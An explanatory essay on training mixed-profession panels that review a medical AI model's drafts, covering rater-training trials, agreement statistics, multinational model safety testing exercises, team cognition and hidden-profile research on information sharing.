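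The 46 experienced professors used the scale no more accurately than the novices, although they had served on an average of 19 review panels and rated their familiarity with it at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the novices. Untrained reviewers in both groups also scored weaker proposals too generously. Sattler and colleagues suggest that academics may carry over habits from grading students, where half marks is a fail, whereas the middle of the NIH scale means "good". A panel whose members come from software engineering, medicine and public administration brings at least three such habits, and its members may not notice because they all use the same numbers.

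But the test was close to a vocabulary test. The researchers took the four descriptions word for word from the NIH scoring criteria, which the video had just explained, and nobody read a proposal. Sattler and colleagues say their result is probably a best case and note that studies of full proposals have found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4. The trial shows that a few minutes can teach experts what the points on a scale mean. It does not show whether they can then recognise a moderate weakness in ten pages of text, which matters more for a panel reading medical drafts.

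A trial with real proposals was less encouraging, though it tested a different method. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation to two kinds of feedback. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's scores with the whole committee's. The other received one report with general information about the previous round. Across 2,398 pairs of reviews, the individual reports did not bring scores closer together, and agreement on scores remained very low in both groups. Reviewers who received the general report agreed more often than the other group on whether a proposal was eligible.

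The individual reports showed reviewers, for example, that they were more lenient than their colleagues. The reports did not include a reference score or an example of a proposal that deserved a 7, so a lenient reviewer could lower every score by a point without learning which proposals deserved lower scores. Reviewers had also finished 70% of their work, on average, before the second report arrived. The trial is therefore evidence against giving reviewers statistics about themselves instead of training, but much weaker evidence against frame-of-reference training.

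The full method can also fail. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them assess trainees who were suturing and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on how the assessment tools performed. One possible reason is that surgeons already share a standard for a good knot, which would leave little to teach. If so, a panel of three professions should gain more from training, but it would be rash to count on that.

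The gains from training also may not last. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a research synthesis, describes a trial of training for manuscript reviewers at the *British Medical Journal*. Reviewers who used a self-teaching package found more errors and rejected more manuscripts, but the benefit did not appear to be long-term. Those who attended a workshop did not improve significantly. Finding errors in a manuscript is closer to the panel's work than rating an employee is, so a hospital should plan refreshers and retest its reviewers some months after the course. None of the raters in these trials were judging AI outputs.

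### Kappa and its blind spots

Hospitals that train reviewers usually want to measure how well the reviewers agree, commonly with Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the engineer and the physician review the same 100 outputs. They agree on flagging 20 and passing 60, and each flags 10 that the other passes, so their raw agreement is 0.80.

Each of them flags 30 outputs in total. If they had chosen those 30 at random, both would flag 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the outputs and both would pass 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so they would agree on 0.58 of them by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

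κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 100 outputs, the margin of error is about 0.19 in either direction, so the hospital couldn't tell whether a rise from 0.52 to 0.60 after training was real.

Very different patterns can produce the same raw agreement, and kappa doesn't always separate them in a useful way.

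| Pattern | Both flag | Both pass | Only engineer flags | Only physician flags | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| One stricter reviewer | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Rare flags | 2 | 78 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

When the physician is simply stricter, kappa rises a little, though this is the pattern a session on where to draw the line could most easily fix. When flags are rare, as they will be if most drafts are sound, kappa falls to almost zero, although the reviewers still agree on 80 outputs. Hesselberg and colleagues had planned to use kappa but switched to Gwet's AC1 for this kind of reason, since AC1 is less sensitive to how common each verdict is.

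AC1 would give about 0.65 for the even split and 0.75 for the rare flags. Despite the higher score for the rare flags, both reviewers flagged only 2 of the 22 outputs that at least one of them flagged. A hospital concerned about dangerous drafts should look at those 22 directly and read the reviewers' reasons, because neither statistic can show that the engineer flagged a draft for its broken formatting and the physician flagged it for its dose.

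Neither statistic measures accuracy, as the panel that adopted the engineer's rule showed. A hospital therefore has to score accuracy separately, as Sattler and colleagues did.

### Two joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes met many of these problems when they tested models together. The institutes belong to an international network whose members include Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested whether the safeguards of two language models held up in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts, so the two models produced about 1,400 responses in each language that used all of it. A third model, the judge model, labelled each response before people did.

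The Singaporean institute wrote a common annotation guide, and each institute annotated between one and three languages separately. Annotators decided whether a response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The guide settled some cases in advance. For instance, a response that begins with a refusal but then complies does not count as a refusal. During annotation, the institutes also found that some responses were gibberish or off topic and fitted neither label well, so after discussion they added an N.A. category.

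Borderline cases remained difficult. One user gave a man's name and address and asked whether a lock of his hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The judge model accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to help the user carry out the test. Annotators also sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and the institutes tried to compensate with spot checks. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer guidance on borderline cases, more labels, more diverse annotators, cross-checking and blind testing.

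Another weakness of the annotation sheet was that it showed the judge model's verdict and reasoning beside the column for the human verdict, which was likely to produce the automation bias described earlier. For the next exercise, which tested AI agents (models that act by using software tools), the institutes moved the judge models' verdicts off the main sheet. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes made this change in response to feedback from the earlier round.

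In this exercise, annotators read everything an agent had done on tasks involving fraud or sensitive information and marked it as a pass or a fail. There was more cross-checking, at least for the English tasks, where institutes from Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations. The annotators still disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. They also disagreed about the rules, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe.

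Some annotators forced a pass or a fail onto unclear cases, whereas others readily chose N.A. These habits can change the reported rate of disagreement between people and judge models, because the institutes left N.A. cases out of the calculation. Each language had 156 tasks per agent. If an annotator and a judge model disagreed on 39 of them, the rate would be 25%. If a more cautious annotator marked 20 of those 39 as N.A., the rate would fall to 19 out of 136, or 14%, and the judge model would look much better without any change in its verdicts.

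Seah and colleagues conclude that testers should agree on pass and fail criteria for each ambiguous task before annotation begins. Their exercises are useful evidence of what goes wrong when people from several institutions judge AI outputs by one guide. The institutes did not evaluate training, since they did not compare annotators with and without the guide. Unlike the panel, they also did not have to release or hold responses, and each language's annotations could stand on their own.

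### Errors, unclear rules and different values

When two reviewers disagree, the trainer has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. One of them may have made an error, as the engineer did by not opening the chart. Showing that reviewer the evidence normally ends the disagreement. In other cases, both reviewers know the facts but the rule allows two readings, as with the agent that sends data to a doctor. Arguing about the case won't settle this for good, so someone with the authority has to write a clearer rule.

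Reviewers may also agree on the facts and on what the rule means but weigh the consequences differently. A blood thinner lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of bleeding. The physician may accept a higher risk of bleeding to prevent a stroke than the evaluator would, and no chart shows which of them is right. Schaekermann and colleagues drew a related distinction between resolvable and irresolvable disagreement in their study of crowd workers deliberating about disputed labels.

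It is hard to tell from the verdicts alone whether reviewers disagree about the facts or about something else. It helps if each reviewer writes down the facts they relied on, the rule they applied and what would change their mind. If a physician says "a normal kidney value" would change their mind, the dispute is about a fact. If they say "nothing about this patient, I just wouldn't take that risk", it probably isn't.

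Some disagreement is only inconsistency, like that of the annotators who changed their verdicts. A hospital can estimate how much by putting a few old drafts back into the queue once the reviewers have forgotten them. If the engineer and the physician each repeat their own verdict on 90% of these drafts, they would agree with each other on only about 90% even with identical standards. In the kappa example, where the reviewers split on 20 of 100 outputs, about 10 of those splits would therefore remain even if training made their standards identical. Discussing those 10 in an alignment session wouldn't help, because they don't come from a difference of opinion.

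An annotator's location can also affect the correct verdict. The Canadian institute annotated the Cantonese responses in the multilingual exercise and applied Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. An annotator in a country where the poem was still protected could have given the opposite verdict, and both would have been correct. Vij and colleagues also report that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to find a direct refusal impolite. Annotators whose guide covers only blunt refusals would therefore misjudge some polite ones. A trainer who treated either difference as an error would make the annotators' judgments worse.

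The main objection to teaching a common standard is that it may erase differences that the panel exists to provide. Editors and funders choose reviewers for their complementary expertise, and Hesselberg and colleagues cite the argument that high agreement among such reviewers may even be worrying. Organisations still have reasons to want high agreement. *The future of societal impact assessment using peer review*, an interview study with evaluators of British research, notes that people associate it with an efficient and fair process.

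*Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a funder that included patients and other stakeholders on its review panels. The patients and stakeholders appeared to score more critically than the scientists, and only 13 of the final top 25 proposals had been in the top 25 after the first phase. After discussion, the scores of scientists and non-scientists agreed strongly. The reviewers may have learned from one another, but participants also described a perceived hierarchy among reviewers and doubts about the non-scientists' technical expertise, so some of the agreement may have been deference. The funder had no comparison group, and the scores can't separate learning from deference.

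Despite this objection, a panel can align its definitions and still record differences in values. All three reviewers can learn what a score of 1 for fit to the patient means, and practise until they find the same kidney value in the same chart. In a separate part of the form, each reviewer then records whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and why. If the evaluator writes that the bleeding risk is too high and the physician writes that it is worth taking, the training has still worked. The hospital should calculate agreement separately for the two parts of the form, and should not expect training to raise agreement on whether the risk is acceptable.

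I find this reply persuasive for most of the panel's work, but the line between definitions and values isn't always clean.

Defining a score of 1 as "could seriously harm the patient" requires a judgment about which harms are serious, and whoever writes the reference scores makes that judgment for everyone. If the developer supplies all the anchor cases, the reviewers from the hospital and the government body will learn the developer's tolerance for risk along with the scale. The three institutions should therefore choose the cases together. If their experts still disagree about a draft, the trainer can show reviewers the full range of scores and the reasons for them, and use other drafts to teach the scale.

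## Learning the task, the roles and who knows what

Reviewers who have learned the same scale also need to know what their task is, who does which part of it, and whom to ask. Otherwise, they can release a draft that nobody checked properly because each assumed that a colleague had opened the laboratory system. Researchers have studied this knowledge in two largely separate traditions. One concerns shared mental models, the similar knowledge that team members hold, and the other concerns transactive memory, which is useful only because members know different things.

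### Similar knowledge and divided knowledge

A shared mental model can be about the team's equipment, its task, its members or how they interact, according to Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. On the panel, that could mean a similar understanding of what the review screen leaves out, what justifies holding a draft, what each reviewer is good at, and who tells the ward about a delay. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains that such models help people predict what their colleagues will do and need. An engineer who knows that the physician can't judge a dose without the latest kidney value will look for that value before the physician asks.

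With transactive memory, the engineer doesn't need to learn anything about kidneys, as long as the engineer trusts the physician's judgement and recognises when to ask her.

A panel of specialists needs both a shared understanding of the task and knowledge of who knows what. The engineer might ask the physician about a dose and hear "fine". She means that the dose is right if the laboratory values are right, but the engineer thinks she has checked the values as well. They knew whom to ask, but they had different ideas of what the answer covered. Even if all three reviewers agree exactly on the steps of a review, the panel can miss a fact that one member has. If the other two don't know that the evaluator has seen the same fault at two other hospitals, they won't ask about it, and it may never come up. This is the difficulty in what psychologists call a hidden profile.

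Researchers measure shared mental models by comparing members' answers. They might ask each reviewer, "Who confirms that the AI model read the laboratory values?" If the engineer and the physician both name the engineer, and the evaluator names the physician, one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees, so similarity on this question is 33%. The team's score is the average over many questions. Researchers can also ask people to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, and use software to compute how much their patterns of ratings overlap.

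Reviewers can agree about who knows what and still be wrong, just as they can with verdicts. If all three name the evaluator as the person to confirm the values, but the evaluator has no access to the laboratory system, similarity is 100% and nobody confirms them. Some studies therefore also measure accuracy, usually by comparing members' answers with an expert's.

Researchers often measure transactive memory by asking members to rate statements about whether they know each other's areas of expertise. Broader questionnaires cover how specialised the members are, how much they trust each other's knowledge and how well they coordinate. Such ratings can be inaccurate because members may mistakenly believe they know who knows what.

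### How closely they are related to performance

The main summary of this research is *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a meta-analysis of 65 studies with 3,738 teams. None of the teams reviewed AI outputs as a panel. Shared cognition of either kind had a correlation of 0.38 with team performance, after correction for imprecise measures. If both are roughly normally distributed, a team in the better half on shared cognition would have about a 62% chance of being in the better half on performance.

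| Correlation with | Shared mental models | Transactive memory |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork behaviour, all teams | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Performance, all teams | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Performance, decision-making teams | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Transactive memory looks more important overall, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Many transactive memory questionnaires measure how well the team coordinates, which is also part of the teamwork behaviour that researchers were trying to predict. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus looked only at studies that measured specialised knowledge, the correlation with performance fell to 0.35, close to the 0.32 for shared mental models.

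For decision-making teams, which are the most similar to a review panel, the order is reversed. But that comparison rests on only nine correlations for shared mental models and six for transactive memory, and the confidence intervals overlap. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the analysis with newer studies and found that shared mental models had become the better predictor of performance across all teams, while transactive memory remained the better predictor of teamwork behaviour. These rankings are not a good basis for a hospital to choose between the two, because only four of the original 65 studies measured both in the same teams, so most of the comparison is between different teams doing different tasks.

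It is also unclear how much of the correlation is causal. Teams may come to understand each other because their work is going well, and capable people may both understand a task better and perform it better. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say their analysis did not address causation because many of the studies were not experiments. The experiments in their database found almost the same correlation with performance as the other studies (0.35 and 0.36). That is mildly reassuring, but assigning training at random doesn't randomize the understanding that results.

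They did find that shared cognition helps predict performance even after accounting for cohesion and teamwork behaviour. Those two together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance between teams, and adding shared cognition raised this to 18.4%. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, concludes that shared cognition matters most when a team's composition, leadership, structure or technology does little to support its performance. A panel whose members work for three different employers and have no common boss may well be such a team.

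### Overseers who went back to grading

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops that provide direct evidence of a faulty mental model in people reviewing AI outputs. Twelve people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience, took part in groups of three. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 41 student answers to each of two exercises, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

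Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many were frustrated. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits of grading" because the answers looked like an exam. The instructions allowed this approach, since they included checking whether the system had assigned points correctly.

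The participants had similar ideas of the task, so they would probably have scored well on a questionnaire about similarity. Aligning with one another would not have helped, because they needed a different idea of the task. On reflection, they proposed checking a selection of answers, such as those with zero or full points, or those where a few points decided whether a student passed. Two groups designed a screen without an accept or reject button for each test, to discourage regrading, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. A participant also suspected that more information about the AI system would have made the shift to overseeing easier.

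These were design workshops, and nobody measured whether the new approaches caught more of the AI's errors. Regrading can be reasonable when there is time, because it gives the reviewer an opinion that doesn't depend on the AI's. But participants regraded by default, without considering whether it suited the task.

The medical panel can't just review a sample of drafts, because it has to decide on every one. It could make a similar mistake if a physician rewrote each answer in her own style, or an engineer treated every awkward sentence as a fault to repair. Before training the reviewers in their roles, the hospital should tell them that the panel's job is to find reasons why a draft could harm the patient and to decide whether to release it, and that someone else can do the rewriting.

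### Learning a colleague's role

Cross-training teaches team members about one another's roles in three ways. Members can hear a colleague explain their work, watch the colleague do it, or practise it themselves. On the panel, the engineer might explain what the model's logs record. The physician might then watch the engineer trace a kidney value from the laboratory system to the model, and finally trace one herself.

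Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male students to training with or without cross-training, and to a high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers found no evidence that the benefit depended on workload, although they had expected it to. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, followed this up with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that practising one another's roles was effective.

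Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, examined how cross-training works in two experiments using computer simulations, one with 45 teams and the other with 49. In both, cross-training gave members a more similar understanding of how their team should interact. Better coordination accounted for the link between this understanding and performance. This is consistent with the idea that people deliver work sooner when they know what a colleague is waiting for.

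The experiments produced conflicting results, however, about how deep the training has to go. Sabella's dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, probably describes the first of them. It compared explanation with observation in 45 teams of psychology students. Practice takes the most time, so other researchers have looked for a quicker substitute. *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* had three-person teams fly simulated helicopter missions after either full cross-training or a shorter version that taught only how the team works together. It found weak support for the benefits of the full version.

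Cross-training may also not be the most useful kind of team training. In a meta-analysis, *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams*, Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007) compared it with teaching teams to coordinate and adapt, and with guiding them in correcting their own teamwork. Team training as a whole had a small to moderate benefit, and the results favoured training that included coordination and adaptation. Salas and colleagues suggest teaching members to change how they coordinate and to get by with less communication.

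That last recommendation needs care on a review panel. Talking less helps a crew under time pressure, but two reviewers who stop explaining their judgments may not discover that they mean different things by "fine".

For reviewers of the medical assistant, explanation and a short period of observation seem worth the time, but extensive practice in each other's roles mostly doesn't. An engineer can't stand in for a physician the way students can swap roles on a simulated radar. The engineer can still learn which facts the physician needs to judge a dose and how long that takes her. The trainer should also tell both of them that an afternoon with a colleague's work doesn't qualify them to check it. Otherwise, a physician who has traced one value through the logs might stop asking the engineer about the harder cases.

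### Training together or separately

Hospitals usually find it easier to send each reviewer on a course separately. *Group versus individual training and group performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) describes a classic experiment in which people learned to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Groups whose members had trained together remembered more and built better radios.

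Liang and colleagues concluded from videotapes of the groups that training together had helped mainly by developing transactive memory, so members could rely on one another for different parts of the procedure. Lewis and Herndon (2011) reviewed the research that followed and reported a consistently positive relationship between transactive memory and group performance in laboratories and in the field.

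But the people who trained together also took the test together, while those who trained separately first met their group at the test. Some of the advantage of joint training could therefore come from group members being used to one another. The videotape analysis can only partly rule this out, because the researchers didn't assign transactive memory at random.

Another difference is that the panel's engineer, physician and evaluator arrive as specialists, whereas nobody in the experiment started as the specialist in one part of the radio, so the groups had to divide up the knowledge themselves. The panel members still don't know exactly what each of them knows. For example, they can't tell from the word "physician" on a name badge whether she has treated many patients with failing kidneys. They also have a harder time finding out whom to trust. People building a radio can try a colleague's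 suggestion and see whether the part fits, but the physician can't easily test the engineer's claim that the model reads a certain format correctly.

Joint training is therefore probably worth the trouble of finding a common date, at least for the part about roles. Reviewers can learn the data protection rules on their own.

### Rehearsing in the trauma room

Simulation lets a team practise its roles on a realistic case without endangering anyone. In a trial reported in *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* (Beaugé, Kusch and colleagues, 2026), 29 trauma teams with 186 members from six hospitals spent six hours treating a mannequin in their own trauma rooms. They worked through five scenarios based on real cases, with a briefing beforehand and a structured discussion, or debrief, afterwards.

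A coin flip decided which version of the training each team received. Both versions taught a standard sequence for treating severely injured patients, along with leadership, delegation and clear communication. One version added seven checklists, which the team leader used to confirm critical steps aloud.

Before and after the training, members answered 54 questions about who is responsible for which task and who should tell whom about a problem or a completed step. Beaugé and colleagues then calculated how similar teammates' answers were. On responsibility for tasks, similarity rose from 61% to 74% with checklists and from 62% to 71% without them. On communication, it rose by only about two percentage points in both groups, from roughly 80%. The scoring explains part of this difference, because the communication questions allowed several answers and overlapping answers earned partial credit.

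The checklists made no significant difference. Agreement about responsibility increased more with the checklists, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). With 29 teams, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Checklist use also seemed to vary between teams, but nobody measured it.

The rise itself is harder to interpret because every team received training. Members answered the same questions twice on the same day, and being asked who calls the radiologist may have led some of them to check with a colleague during the first break. They also spent six hours working together, which might have improved their agreement without any instructor. Because these influences were present in both groups, comparing the groups removes them from the result, but it also removes the effect of training that the groups shared.

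Similarity on responsibility rose by about 12 points in the group with checklists and 9 in the other. Random assignment supports conclusions only about the difference of roughly 3 points, which the checklists may have added. The other 9 points are the combined result of the training, the questionnaire and the day spent together. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a third group of teams that answered the questionnaire twice with six hours of ordinary work in between.

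Five rehearsals likely taught at least some team members who does what, so some of the 9 points probably come from the training. It is unclear whether they help patients, because Beaugé and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the shared understanding or the teams' performance. They also tested each team only once after the training.

Each team also came from a single hospital. People from different organisations may disagree about what the problem is, which researchers call a representational gap, and the trial did not test whether a day of simulation would close it.

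A panel could use the same format at little cost, with an old draft and a copy of the patient's record in place of the mannequin. The trainer could remove a laboratory value from the model's input and see whether anyone asks for it, and whom they ask.

### When a colleague leaves

Developers and hospitals reassign people, so a panel that trained together in March may have a different engineer by May. Replacing one person breaks up two of the three pairs in a panel of three, but only four of the ten pairs in a panel of five. Small panels therefore lose a larger share of what their members have learned about each other whenever someone leaves.

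Knowledge attached to roles survives changes in membership. A new engineer can learn from a written guide that the engineer's job is to confirm which values reached the model, and that "hold" means a second look. Beaugé and colleagues point out that protocols and guidelines largely fix who is responsible for what in a trauma room, while communication depends more on the hospital's culture and on who is present. A hospital can likewise expect a newcomer to its panel to learn the duties faster than the habits of conversation.

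General teamwork skills may also carry over. Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, studied 16 three-person teams that all learned a complex task. Half the teams first took a course on skills such as problem-solving, setting goals and allocating roles, and they developed better transactive memory and performed better. With only eight teams in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The course taught people how to divide up work rather than who their colleagues were, so a reviewer could take that knowledge to the next panel, though the study did not test whether this happens.

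The departing engineer takes away more specific knowledge. For example, the engineer once repaired the import of laboratory values and remembers which ward uses an odd format. The physician also loses what she had learned about when to believe this engineer.

The greater danger is that the remaining members keep relying on an arrangement that no longer works. If the physician has always left the laboratory formats to the engineer, she may leave them to the new engineer too, who has never heard of the problem. She will see nothing on the screen to show that this check has stopped. A panel without transactive memory would not have this particular blind spot, because everybody would know they had to ask. The panel should therefore review its division of work whenever a member changes, and not wait for the yearly refresher.

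### What can each reviewer verify?

A half-hour exercise could give the panel a first map of who knows what, though nobody has tested the exercise. The trainer takes an old draft about a blood thinner and lists the claims that must be true before the panel can safely release it. Each reviewer then writes down, without consulting the others, which claims they could verify themselves with their current access and training.

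| Claim | Engineer | Physician | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model received the latest kidney value | Can verify | Cannot | Cannot |
| The dose suits this patient | Cannot | Can verify | Cannot |
| The guideline says what the draft quotes | Can verify | Can verify | Can verify |
| Other hospitals have not reported this error | Cannot | Cannot | Can verify |
| The patient takes no other blood thinner at home | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

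Before they compare notes, each reviewer also predicts what the other two will write about each of five claims, which makes ten predictions per person and 30 for the panel. If 18 are right in the first session and 27 are right some months later with a different draft, the reviewers have probably learned more about one another. This measure is stricter than asking them whether they feel they know each other's expertise.

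People may overestimate what they can verify, so the trainer should ask for a demonstration. The engineer might find the kidney value in the developer's logs, or might discover that the logs record what the model received but not when the laboratory measured it. If the measurement time is missing, "can verify" becomes "can verify in part", and the panel needs someone with access to the laboratory system.

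The reviewers then decide who checks what. Where only one of them has the expertise, the others add little by checking too. Suppose the physician catches 90% of dangerous doses and each of her two colleagues would catch 20%, independently of her and of each other. Together, the three would catch only 93.6%. The panel would do better to give the physician more time. Anyone can check the quotation from the guideline, though, so each reviewer may assume that somebody else has. The panel should name one person to check it, or two people working separately if an error in it could harm the patient.

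The last row is the most useful. All three reviewers might have approved the draft because each was satisfied with their own part, although none of them could know what the patient takes at home. A hospital pharmacist could find out by calling the patient's family or local pharmacy. Until someone does, the panel should either hold the draft or release it with a clear instruction to the ward to ask first.

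## Bringing specialist information and dissent into the discussion

Even when reviewers know who knows what, the person with the decisive fact may not share it. Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone. They have studied these problems since the 1980s, mostly with students choosing between job candidates or murder suspects. Hardly any of the evidence comes from people reviewing AI outputs.

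### Three reasons to release, three to hold

Suppose a new draft recommends the standard dose of a blood thinner. All three reviewers know three reasons to release it. The dose matches the guideline, the drug is the usual one for this diagnosis, and the patient could have a stroke if treatment starts late. Each reviewer also knows a different reason to hold it. The engineer has seen in the logs that the model used a kidney value from three months ago. The physician knows that the patient was badly dehydrated last week, which can harm the kidneys. The evaluator knows of two hospitals where the assistant recommended too high a dose after using an old kidney value.

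Together, these facts make it likely that the dose is too high, but none of them is alarming alone. Old values are often still right, the physician assumes the model used this week's value, and the evaluator doesn't know which value the model used here.

In this example, each reason to release counts for 1 point and each reason to hold counts for 2, because equal weights would produce a tie when all six reasons are pooled. Each of the three reviewers starts with 3 points for release and 2 for holding, and so favours release. Together, the six reasons give 3 points for release and 6 for holding. A reviewer who heard just one more reason to hold would favour holding, by 4 points to 3.

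The discussion may not bring out even one reason to hold. If the engineer opens with "looks fine to me" and the others agree, they may see nothing left to discuss. If they do go on, any of the three reviewers could mention a given reason to release, but only one knows each of the three reasons to hold. Suppose a reviewer mentions a fact that supports their own view 40% of the time. Each reason to release then has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of coming up. A reviewer who mentions a reason to hold is arguing against their own verdict, and might do so only 20% of the time. The chance that no reason to hold comes up is then 0.8³ = 51%, and the chance that all three do is under 1%.

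The evaluator may mention the two hospitals, but the others can't confirm the story. The National Communication Association explains that groups tend to respond less warmly to a fact that only one member knows, so that member may not repeat it. Members who mention what everybody knows seem more competent and have more influence. The engineer says again that the dose matches the guideline, the physician nods, and the panel releases the draft. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for hearing the same argument several times, so they may give a repeated reason too much weight.

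Reviewers may also discount facts they have heard. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that people judged new information by how well it fitted their existing preference, even when working alone. Faulmüller and colleagues later calculated that this effect alone would cause almost half of all groups to fail to solve a hidden profile, even if members shared every fact.

### How often groups fail

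In the first experiment of this kind, described in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students read profiles of three candidates for student president and chose one. The best candidate had eight attractive qualities, and the other two had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of the 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight attractive qualities, although the four members together had the full profiles. Of these groups, 18% chose the best candidate.

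Discussion mostly reinforced what people already thought. In one version of the experiment, support for the candidate whom the partial profiles favoured rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after. Seven groups with partial profiles did choose the best candidate, and in each group at least two members had preferred that candidate from the start.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 65 studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. According to Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, the meta-analysis's two main correlations with decision quality were 0.56 for coverage, the extent to which a group brought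 out the facts that only one member knew, and 0.25 for focus, the extent to which the discussion concentrated on those facts.

Suppose one panel makes 15 remarks and mentions each of the three reasons to hold once. Its coverage is 100% and its focus is 20%. Another panel mentions only the dehydration but devotes half its remarks to it, so its coverage is 33% and its focus is 50%. The correlations suggest that the first panel is better off, so a trainer should make sure that each fact comes up but needn't stop reviewers from talking about what they all know.

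Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases and found that the teams discussed facts known to all members more often, and earlier, than facts known to only one. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, tested 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who make such decisions professionally. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. The groups were still fairly confident and satisfied, and neither confidence nor satisfaction was noticeably related to choosing correctly.

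These failure rates don't measure how often real panels go wrong, because researchers deliberately divide the facts so that most members start out preferring the wrong option. Stasser and Titus point out that when the facts are divided less unfavorably, a group can follow its first impression and be right. In many experiments, researchers also take away the information sheets before the discussion, whereas reviewers can keep the chart and the logs open. But hospitals pay for a panel of three professions because in some cases one person's view isn't enough.

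### Getting more facts into the discussion

Several methods get people to mention more facts, but there is no sign that people then make better decisions. Nicholson and colleagues sort earlier experiments by these two outcomes, and a few of the methods they list would be easy to use on a panel.

| Method | More facts exchanged | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Making the group accountable to an outside audience | No | No |
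| Training in group decision-making | Yes | Not shown |
| Assigning each member an option to defend | Yes | No |
| Making clear who knows what | Yes | Yes |
| Having the group rank all the options | Yes | Yes |

The training in the second row comes from *Information sharing in decision-making groups* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys, 1994), in which groups of three chose someone to teach an introductory psychology course. Trained groups discussed more of both the facts that everyone had and the facts that only one member had. Untrained groups began with the common facts and turned to the others later, while trained groups mixed the two throughout. An untrained panel that stops early would therefore mostly lose the facts only one reviewer has. But the training didn't specifically favour those facts, and a panel that discusses more of both kinds may only become more certain of its first impression.

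Asking people to hold back their verdicts is better supported by evidence. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), whose results Nicholson and colleagues report, told some groups to go through the facts before anyone stated a preference and others to begin with preferences. The facts-first groups solved the hidden profile 40% of the time, and the others 7%. In a companion experiment, people worked alone, and some were shown invented preferences attributed to colleagues. Of those who saw no preferences, 61% found the best answer, compared with 28% of those who did, even when one of the invented colleagues favoured it. Since there were no real colleagues to argue with, simply knowing what others think seems to make people use the facts less well.

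Assigning expert roles also improved both the sharing of facts and the decisions in an experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), the basis for the fourth row of the table. Roles put transactive memory to use in a meeting by giving the others a reason to believe a fact they can't check. If everybody knows that the evaluator follows error reports from other hospitals, the story about the two hospitals sounds less like gossip.

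Reviewers may also share more of what they know if they know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups solve a murder case. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did better when members held unique clues. Strangers tended to add up their individual opinions, whereas people who knew each other pooled their information. Reviewers from three institutions start as strangers, which is another reason to train them together.

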